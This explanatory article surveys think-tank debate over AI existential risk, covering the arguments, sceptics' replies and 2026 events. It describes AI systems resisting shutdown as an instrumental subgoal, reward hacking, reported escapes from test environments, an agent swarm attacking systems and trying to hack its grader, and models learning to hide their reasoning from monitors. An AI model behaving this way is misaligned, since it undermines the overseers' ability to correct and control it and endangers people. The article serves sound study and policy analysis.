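# How policy think tanks have responded to arguments that AI could cause human extinction or global catastrophe

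## The warnings and the institutes that answered them

A policy institute, or think tank, researches public policy and tries to inform or influence it. Some, like the Brookings Institution and RAND in the United States, employ hundreds of people and cover subjects from health care to nuclear strategy. Others have a small staff and study a single subject. Since 2023, many have had to take a view on the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human being or permanently take control of the future away from people.

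The claim that AI poses a serious existential risk comes from AI researchers, campaign groups and the heads of the companies that build the most advanced systems. Sceptics doubt the claim, or doubt that it should guide policy. Writers at the institutes fall on both sides, but they rarely call an AI catastrophe impossible and disagree mostly about how likely it is and how soon it could come.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

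An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls a catastrophe existential if humanity could never recover from it. Besides extinction, the paper gives the example of a permanent dystopia. A small group could create one, for example, by using AI for censorship and mass surveillance to make its power irreversible. This would count as existential even if everyone survived, because no later generation could undo it.

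Extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies. An engineered disease that killed everyone except the people on a few remote islands would not qualify.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to civilisation on a global scale, whether or not it causes extinction. The standard comparison is the Black Death, which Hendrycks and colleagues say killed 200 million people, equivalent to four billion in today's population. Their figure is at the high end of historians' estimates, but the comparison also holds with a lower one. Humanity recovered, so the deadliest event they know of was neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe.

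The distinction matters because evidence about one of these risks may not bear on another. RAND researchers have studied whether AI could kill every last person, but no answer to that question would settle whether AI could leave people alive but powerless. Estimates also vary with the wording. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as giving a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" within 20 years and a more than 50% chance of "the existential threat". He may have changed his mind between the two estimates, but the higher one also covers a broader risk and has no time limit.

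Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that affect them. It can be brief and local, as when a program runs out of control on one company's servers until someone cuts the power. Proponents of the catastrophe arguments worry about the irreversible kind. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in the journal *Science*, lists irreversible loss of control alongside malicious use and large-scale social harm.

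### The argument in four steps

Proponents differ over details, but most versions of their case have the same skeleton:

1. AI becomes far more capable than people.
2. It is misaligned, or people misuse it.
3. It gains enough power to do irreversible harm.
4. People fail to stop it.

The warnings start from the claim that AI progress leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds them across nearly all. The usual route proposed from one to the other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist I.J. Good described this idea in 1965.

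Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. They point out that in the board game Go, AI went within about a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can give a machine ten times the computing power by connecting more chips, whereas evolution could enlarge the human brain only as far as the birth canal allowed. This is decent evidence that human ability is not a natural limit for AI. It is much weaker evidence about when AI might surpass people, since Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most human work has neither.

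Capability alone does not cause harm, so the second step in the argument is a harmful aim, which can arise in two ways. One is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The Brookings commentary gives the example of an agent that developers trained to compete in a computer race by rewarding it for game points. The agent learned to go round in circles collecting points without ever finishing. The worry is that a system able to act in the world and outthink the people who set its task could make the same mistake.

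Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Hendrycks and colleagues open their discussion of it with Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose members wanted to bring about the end of the world. In March 1995 the cult released a poisonous liquid on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people. The researchers think AI might make it easier for people with such aims to achieve them, for instance by helping those without training to make a pathogen.

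To explain why a misaligned system would seek power, proponents usually use a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which the Brookings commentary retells. A superintelligent system is given the task of making paper clips. It takes resources from everything else because more resources mean more paper clips. It also resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't make paper clips when it is off. Survival becomes a subgoal of the task even though nobody specified it. Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's most cited scientists, calls this survival subgoal the most dangerous scenario. MIRI draws the harshest conclusion, that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

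Hendrycks and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, rogue AIs, an "AI race" and organisational risks. The last two are mostly reasons why nobody would prevent a catastrophe. Companies and armies may hand decisions to AI systems because they expect their rivals to do so. Even expert organisations have accidents with dangerous technology, as at Chernobyl or with the space shuttle Challenger, and an AI developer could leak a dangerous model or ignore its own staff's concerns.

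Sceptics often accept this chain and use it to argue against the conclusion. Daniel Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) lists similar steps: AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire objectives that conflict with human interests, and get the autonomy and resources to act on them; people would have to fail to notice or contain it; and it would have to overcome any remaining technical, institutional and physical barriers. His list covers misalignment but not the other route, in which a person gives the AI a hostile objective.

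The outcome requires all four steps, so its probability is the product of four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If each step has a 50% chance, the overall probability is about 6%. An overall probability of 10% requires the steps to average about 56%. If each step has a 10% chance, the overall probability is one in 10,000. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the overall probability.

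The probabilities of the steps also depend on one another. A system far beyond human ability is harder to stop than one slightly beyond it, so anyone who accepts at the first step that AI will far surpass humans has reason to raise the probabilities of the later steps. This is probably why so much of the dispute comes back to how fast AI is improving.

### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". The concern reached the front pages in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, issued an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments". The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

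In May several hundred AI researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where Hendrycks and colleagues work. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The letter had called for a specific action, but the statement proposed no measure and gave no probability or date, which made it easy to sign and nearly impossible to test.

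Institutes were arguing about these warnings within weeks. In June R Street (2023), a free-market institute in Washington, acknowledged growing concern about superintelligence and autonomous weapons. It recommended constant communication among countries and developers, and called bans and pauses futile because many nations would not go along with them. In September Brookings (2023) held an online event with Dan Hendrycks and R Street's Adam Thierer on the same panel.

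The US Senate held a forum on "risk, alignment, and doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023, part of a series that Senator Chuck Schumer convened. Hodan Omaar submitted a statement for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington institute that generally favours rapid innovation. Others were proposing new international bodies, some modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Omaar thought one of the most necessary tasks at that stage was to understand the threat vectors, the routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe.

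International conferences on AI in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, but at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 policymakers turned away from existential risk. The Brookings commentary, published that July, welcomed the change for the time being. In a January 2026 essay, summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that AI "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language that sounded like religion or science fiction. But he thought the later enthusiasm for AI's opportunities ignored real threats, and that the danger was much closer than it had been in 2023.

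Events that summer made his point more persuasive. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The researcher, Jacob Coxon, had spent three years at the two companies. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

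Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's complaint was fairly specific. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

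A reply from a colleague who stayed got as much news coverage as the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right and that people at the company sincerely believe AI could end the human race. He personally estimated the chance at ">10% within the next decade", whereas the 2023 statement had given no probability or time frame. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

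Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low, and described the 10% as the chance of extinction without proper safeguards. The post that Stanciuc quotes contains no such condition. Hubinger's own words read more naturally as a 10% chance with everyone's precautions already counted, which is a much stronger claim than a 10% chance if nobody takes precautions.

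The head of the company, Dario Amodei, joined in on Saturday 12 September (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the industry to increase models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. He wrote that since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

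Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a global catastrophe, though far short of extinction. He expected the possible damage to keep growing as AI became more powerful.

His plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

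Amodei made the most prominent call for restraint in 2026, but he did not ask for a halt. He thought the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the danger; studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In November he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

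Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the plan would let the industry police itself. The warnings seem to have reached the public. In a Blue Rose Research poll dated 9 September, cited by Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 64% of roughly 2,300 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Blue Rose is a Democratic-aligned firm, and ITIF had already accused it of asking leading questions about AI, so the 64% figure deserves some suspicion.

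Several institutes answered within days. The Center for Data Innovation published on 16 September, and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market institute in Washington, had at least two articles out by 21 September. Scholars from across Brookings contributed to a joint reply the same month, Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*

### How the institutes divide

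The clearest way to sort the institutes is by what their authors conclude.

Some think tank writers dismiss the risk. AEI's James Pethokoukis (2026) calls the concern "techno-panic" in the title of *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*. Writers at ITIF and the Center for Data Innovation are also dismissive, but less completely. Castro sees no empirical basis for any probability of extinction, yet he still wants governments and companies to test dangerous capabilities and study alignment. He objects to restricting AI development on the basis of a frightening possibility. R Street's position in 2023 was similar. It took the concern seriously enough to recommend a response, and directed its scorn at pauses and global regulators.

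Others call the risk possible but not urgent, and a Brookings commentary from July 2025 is the best example. It accepts almost all of the misalignment argument and calls developing superintelligence "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on the problem. But it also argues that such systems are far off, so policymakers should spend most of their limited time and money on more immediate dangers.

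The argument depends entirely on the second claim, because without the remoteness the same premises would make the problem pressing. The commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later, Amodei described AI's contribution to AI research as the main reason for a sharp acceleration.

Other organisations put present harms first, including AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that investigates automated decision-making. Unlike Brookings, they object to talk of extinction itself, however near or distant the danger is. TechTarget's *AI existential risk* quotes an ethicist named Gupta, who declined to sign open letters like those of 2023 because he saw them as virtue signalling without action. He argued that doomsday stories use up time and resources and confuse the discussion that sound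 policy needs, which would mean that even a true warning about extinction can do damage.

RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) have backgrounds in defence and security, and they study the risk as a security problem. Researchers in this tradition ask who or what could cause the harm, by which means, and which safeguards would prevent it. They can do useful work on those questions without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* criticises the European Union's AI Act for doing little about existential risk while limiting AI's benefits, and recommends rules that address the "big risks" without limiting those benefits.

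Finally, some organisations exist to reduce the risk, including the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They issue many of the warnings as well as analysing them, and they do not all expect the same outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues call the risks "serious but not insurmountable" and recommend legal liability, audits and better safety cultures. MIRI staff expect catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, and want a policy response aggressive enough to prevent that.

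These labels fit papers better than they fit institutes. Every Brookings publication carries a notice that it represents only the views of its authors, and the July 2025 commentary adds that Meta, which builds AI models, gives the institution unrestricted money but had no influence on the findings. RAND's standard notice distinguishes its publications from the opinions of the clients and sponsors who pay for research, but doesn't specify how far RAND as a whole endorses any one publication. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* is on RAND's website as part of its external publication series, but that doesn't make it RAND's position on AI. MIRI is an exception, since its staff write "we believe" and present the argument as the institute's own.

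Views within the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) differ widely. Days before Pethokoukis wrote of a techno-panic on AEI's website, the same site published *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), which treats a slower pace as a workable option for the United States, provided China shows matching restraint.

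## Conceptual arguments: could an AI system come to act against people?

Much of the institutes' early writing on AI catastrophe dealt with the nature of AI systems rather than the behaviour of particular ones. Sceptics argued that AI is a tool without goals of its own, that the threat is too vague to rank with pandemics or nuclear war, and that intelligence is not the same as power. The main reply from proponents of the catastrophe arguments is that, whatever long-term goal a system pursues, it will usually do better if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction.

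### Is AI only a tool?

In its July 2025 commentary, Brookings argued that AI models, even superintelligent ones, do nothing unless people tell them to. It said that developers have to build purposes into a model for it to function at all, and that users are mistaken when they think those purposes are the model's own. If so, a superintelligent system would just be a very good tool.

The same Brookings commentary then withdraws most of this, calling the tool view "benign" and faulting it for ignoring the alignment problem. A system without free will can still do serious harm if developers specify its task wrongly. The only claim left is that AI has no will of its own, and the misalignment argument doesn't depend on AI having one.

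Task misspecification means describing a task so that a system can satisfy the description without doing what its developers wanted. The Brookings example is the agent that circled for points in a computer boat race. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that finishing earns 1,000 points and ends the race, while a short loop past some targets earns 50 points and the boat can repeat it indefinitely. After 21 loops, the circling boat has more points than one that finished, and its lead keeps growing. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, so the agent learns to circle even though nothing has malfunctioned.

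Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives two more examples of agents that behaved in ways their developers did not intend. In the first, the developers rewarded the wrong thing, a low number of visibly dry tomatoes, and the agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In the second, the developers rewarded the right thing, opening chests, but the agent also learned the goal of collecting the keys it used to open them. In a setting with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

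MIRI considers failures like the key-collecting one more fundamental, because developers have no way to give a system a particular goal or to verify that it has that goal. Its researchers compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, but people ended up with a liking for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed.

Bateman and Soares' *Will AI Kill Us All* (2025) is a podcast interview from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy institute in Washington. In it, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explains that engineers do not write the rules a modern AI system follows. They gather data and computing power, and an automatic process uses the data to adjust the numbers inside the system. The engineers understand that process but not its result. Soares compares them to animal breeders who know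 all about the pens and nothing about DNA.

The tool objection is a weak challenge to the step from capability to a harmful aim. It also doesn't address misuse, since a tool that does whatever its user says would have done so for Aum Shinrikyo. The objection would be stronger if errors like the boat's became rare as systems grew more capable, but the swarm attack that Amodei cited in September 2026 counts against that. A defender of the tool view could answer that somebody had set the agents a task and that the attacks were a means to it. That is probably right, but proponents of the risk argument also expect the trouble to start that way.

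### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. The definition does not refer to desires or feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, plays to win, adjusts immediately when an opponent disrupts its plans, and never goes easy on anyone. MIRI expects more general systems to develop the same persistence because customers want AI that can complete long, difficult projects, which keep running into unforeseen obstacles.

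One of MIRI's examples is a system with the goal of moving a ball up a hill. The rest of the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If people switch the system off, the ball is less likely to reach the top. This is the survival subgoal from the paper clip story.
2. If people give the system a different goal, the ball is again less likely to reach the top. Judged by the present goal, being open to correction is a disadvantage.
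3. More energy, machines and influence all improve the odds of getting the ball up the hill.
4. A person who stands in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

The four points would still hold if the goal involving the ball were replaced with curing a disease or increasing a company's sales. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is one pursued as a means to something else.

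None of this is dangerous in a weak system, because its owners can shut it down even if it resists correction. It becomes an argument about catastrophe only when combined with the premise that AI far surpasses people. Soares compares the result to building a skyscraper on an ants' nest, where the builders have nothing against the ants but need the site. MIRI adds that people would be potential rivals, because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals.

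An obvious response is to give the system a modest goal that it can finish. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* retells a version of the paper clip story meant to show that this would not be enough. The system is told to make exactly a million paper clips, and it does. But it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it checks again and again, and eventually turns the solar system into equipment for counting paper clips. The story works only if getting the count right is the system's only goal. A system whose goal also included even a small penalty for effort or side effects would stop checking fairly soon.

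According to AI Frontiers, the classic arguments now have significant weaknesses for a related reason: today's most advanced systems are much more like people than Bostrom, Stuart Russell or Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky could have anticipated. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they usually don't follow instructions as literally as a genie would. AI Frontiers still considers these systems risky.

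### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad, a philosopher, has written the most careful reply to the convergence argument. He addresses Joe Carlsmith's version, which has six premises, and questions only the two that depend on instrumental convergence. The first is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The second is that some misaligned systems will seek power over people.

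He thinks proponents conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many possible goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Only the strongest claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and the ball on the hill illustrates only the weakest.

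Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. To predict catastrophe, proponents have to show that AI systems will lack such competing values, or hold them so weakly that the gain in power outweighs them.

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an idealised agent that moves between a limited number of states, collects a reward in each and always follows the best available plan. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself. In a simplified case, the agent must choose between shutdown and a room containing three states, and it can remain in any of the three. If four different rewards are assigned at random, one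 to each state, the largest lands in the room three times out of four, so a patient agent prefers the room that often. The theorem generalises this counting to show that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards, choices that keep more options open are at least as likely to be best.

Thorstad's best objection is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the argument from the number of states implies that most agents would choose to go there, so developers could make a dangerous system safe by telling it about Dreamland. That sounds absurd, because a sophisticated agent would notice that counting sheep forever is not much different from being off. But if the agent would notice this, the number of states is not a good guide to what it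 would do.

The theorem also does not establish the conclusion people draw from it. Turner and colleagues proved a result about keeping options open, and only conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. An agent acts on the rewards it has, so what it would do with shuffled rewards matters only if training selects goals more or less at random, which the theorem does not show.

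Thorstad is less convincing when he turns to real systems. Using a scenario from Russell, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understands what people would object to, but poor evidence about what a much more capable system would do with real power. MIRI anticipates this kind of evidence, arguing that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. Tests of what models do are more informative than tests of what they say.

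So Thorstad shows that the leading arguments do not establish the strongest claim, not that the claim is false. How much this matters depends on how confident a proponent is. MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response, an estimate that requires catastrophic power-seeking to be close to certain. An estimate of 10% requires it only to be a serious possibility. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, state the argument more defensibly, as a claim about what advanced systems are likely to do under certain assumptions.

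### "Vague and speculative"

David Moschella's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, published by ITIF in June 2023, goes almost word by word through the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety had recently released. Moschella wrote that to "mitigate" a risk usually means that nobody can eliminate it. He argued that this is true of pandemics and nuclear war, whose horrors are real, but that many AI risks are still "vague and speculative" and others look manageable.

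Moschella thought AI should not be compared to a virus or to nuclear bombs. People try to contain or eradicate a virus, but they want to use AI because it is a valuable tool. Nuclear bombs are weapons, and AI is not primarily a military technology. He preferred to compare AI to climate change. Like fossil fuels, AI is widely used and brings great benefits, and its harms build up over time, which leaves time for warnings, scientific panels and gradual adjustment.

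These differences are real, but they mostly concern what to do about the risk. The statement ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, without claiming that AI spreads as a virus does or that governments should control it as they control plutonium. The climate comparison also assumes that there would be decades for international negotiation, which is in dispute, since proponents fear recursive self-improvement because it might not leave that much time. Moschella answered that machine intelligence surpassing people "won't happen for a very long time, if ever". His case depends heavily on this claim, but he gave no argument for it.

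The objection that the argument is vague is harder to dismiss. MIRI concedes that nobody can predict the specifics of what a superintelligence would do, but replies that most of the goals such a system could have would be very bad for people, whatever the details. It quotes Russell, who compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people, and assumes people would then lose at some point. MIRI's researchers also reject the idea that not knowing the details makes good and bad outcomes equally likely. They compare this to a lottery ticket, which either wins or loses but does not have a 50% chance of winning.

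This is a fair point about logic, but people expect to lose to chess programs because those programs have beaten so many people at a game with fixed rules. There is no similar record for superintelligence. Moschella also had reason to complain that a forecast is difficult to check in advance when it gives the outcome but none of the steps leading to it.

He found little evidence that people "would not remain in ultimate control", and called the idea of AI turning on humans the stuff of science fiction. Repeated, documented escapes from human control would therefore count against his view. The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 are a modest example. They make the threat more specific than it was in 2023, although people remained in ultimate control.

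The objection has little force against misuse. Moschella's answer to concerns about criminals using AI anonymously was that criminals have always used new technologies. That may be an adequate answer for fraud, but it offers little reassurance about an engineered disease, where the mechanism is fairly clear and one success could cause a catastrophe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible, when the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it.

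### Does intelligence bring power?

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and has studied information technology policy for four decades, thinks the fear of AI rests on mistakes about both society and machines. He makes this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), which presented an earlier version of the article, listed fallacies behind the extinction scenarios, including anthropomorphism (treating machines as if they were people) and the notion of a general machine intelligence like that of humans.

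According to Georgia Tech, his university, Mueller noticed that people worried about artificial general intelligence could not agree on a definition of it. He concluded that society shapes how far AI can go, and that the right policy depends on the application. This is sensible advice for medical software or credit scoring, but it doesn't fully answer the catastrophe argument, because proponents fear that society could lose the ability to decide.

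The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more developed account in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They propose setting aside the concept of intelligence and distinguishing capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to change its surroundings). In these terms, the fear is a two-step sequence in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control.

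Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they disagree with proponents about where people can intervene. Proponents doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on making powerful systems well behaved. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will work and would rather keep systems from accumulating power.

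They support this with human history. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but technology has made them vastly more powerful. Soares uses the same history to argue the opposite. Humans started out naked on the savanna and ended up making nuclear weapons without anyone handing them the weapons first. Both are right about the facts. Chimpanzees have had just as long and have built nothing comparable, so intelligence clearly matters. But people needed many thousands of years and a great deal of cooperation to turn it into power. The two sides disagree about how far AI could shorten that process.

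MIRI's researchers think AI could enormously shorten the time research takes. They ask readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at 10,000 times human speed and so get through about two centuries of thinking each week. They admit that experiments would slow this nation down, just as a car 100 times faster would not make grocery shopping 100 times faster. But they argue that fast thinkers would plan carefully, run simulations and choose small machines or microorganisms that can be tested quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think the delays would be much harder to reduce, because learning about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people and organisations, which societies will not let AI developers speed up at will.

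The two computer scientists also list many ways to keep control of AI systems. Operators can give a system access only to what it needs for its job, make its actions reversible, install circuit breakers that halt it at set limits, or have simpler and more reliable AI systems monitor the capable ones. They do not recommend that a person approve every decision, because either the person would start approving decisions without properly reviewing them or a less careful competitor would win. They expect market forces to encourage much of this control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

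MIRI replies that a superintelligence buried underground without a network connection would be safe but useless. People are building AI because they want it to have large effects, so they will give it the access it needs. Soares recalls that when he and his colleagues raised the danger years ago, people assured them that no one would ever let such a system onto the internet and that only trained gatekeepers would talk to it. Companies then connected their systems to the internet as soon as they could.

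This is probably the best evidence against relying on restraint, although it shows only that companies gave access to systems they considered harmless. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists the claim that control is sufficient without alignment among six theses it disputes in the essay. Control could become weak even in the future Narayanan himself describes. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he has described AI systems to which chief executives could hand over most or all of a company's big decisions. An executive who did so would still have the authority to overrule the system, but might rarely know when to use it.

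*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the related argument that more intelligent species do not automatically wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The paper also argues that AI depends on people for power stations, chips and mines, so a superintelligence that understood its situation would want to keep people alive.

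AI systems do depend on people, but Richards and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence would end if mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were all automated. MIRI compares people in that position to horses after the arrival of the car. The argument is useful because it identifies something to watch. Full automation of those industries would take a long time and would be hard to miss, and each stage would give people an opportunity to intervene.

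These objections all apply to the steps at which AI gains power and people fail to stop it. They are weaker against misuse, since a terrorist who controls an AI system has no reason to install the circuit breakers. Richards and colleagues grant that misuse could cause mass death even without superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor list misuse as a separate risk and leave military AI out of their analysis. They present their essay as a description of the median outcome, without attaching probabilities, so someone could accept all of it and still think a catastrophe has a 5% or 10% chance.

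### Would people notice in time?

The Carnegie interviewer, Jon Bateman, pressed Soares on the last step, in which people fail to stop the system. He argued that humanity built its civilisation with nothing smarter watching, whereas an AI system would have to do the same while people watched it, perhaps read its thoughts, and kept a finger on "the big red button".

Soares agreed that this gives people more of a chance. He was still pessimistic because the test that matters can happen only once. Researchers can learn from an alignment method that fails on a weak system in a laboratory, but nobody can try again after one fails on a system capable of escaping and taking control of the world's resources. He added that weak systems had already made apparent escape attempts in laboratory tests, though he said the systems might have been playing a role.

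Bateman then asked why an escaped AI would be any worse than a cartel or a terrorist group, which police and intelligence agencies already know how to fight. Soares conceded that the world might recover from some early losses of control, but he thought it could not recover if a system passed a certain level of ability, for example if it could design its own biological material. He put at least as much weight on human incompetence. He did not think the real world behaves like the stories one can always tell in which everyone is prepared and the data centres have large off switches.

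Soares was weaker on why current alignment research will not work. Bateman pointed out that many researchers share the worry and are trying to solve the problem, for instance by reading the internal workings of models. Soares mostly answered that a 25% chance of everyone dying would be an insane gamble, and that nobody would keep a bridge open at those odds. That is a reason not to take the gamble, but it does not explain why the research would fail. MIRI gives a better answer in its written statement. It argues that the same machinery makes a system both useful and dangerous, so there is no separate "badness" for researchers to find and remove, and that training against suspicious thoughts may only teach a system to hide them.

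The claim that there is only one chance also depends on how quickly AI improves. When MIRI posted its statement on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, a commenter objected that the statement effectively relies on a very fast takeoff, a very quick rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If developers instead had several years with systems near the human level, they could make many mistakes and survive them. The final test would still be new, but it would be a much smaller leap.

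Both sides have named evidence that could change a reader's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly outperformed them at either, that would undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that people with AI assistance can keep up. Their broader position is harder to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call it almost tautological and remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem that way to the people who hold them.

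Soares told undecided listeners to watch whether AI systems become able to carry out difficult tasks on their own initiative over long periods. If they do, he said, people should reconsider whether the field is moving towards systems that act for themselves. This is a fair test of whether goal-oriented AI is coming, but not of whether such AI would act against people. His position on that question is lopsided. He treats a failed escape attempt in the laboratory as a warning but gives little weight to good behaviour there, because a system with bad aims would also behave well until it had a real opportunity to pursue them.

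## Historical comparisons and questions of motive

No superintelligence exists to study, so many sceptics argue from the long record of predicted disasters that never came. They reason that if nearly all such predictions were wrong, the prediction of an AI catastrophe probably is too. The question of why people keep making these predictions has led each side to ask who funds the other.

### Earlier panics

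In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, then head of its technology programme, calls the claim that AI threatens human existence "nonsense with no basis in fact" and the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. He cites *The New Republic*'s 1964 announcement of an age of famine, which was followed by an age of obesity. He also cites writers in the early 1970s who thought the earth could not sustain four billion people, though eight billion now live on it, and peak oil, the fear that oil production would soon reach its maximum and then decline for good. ITIF has similarly compared fears about AI to those about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

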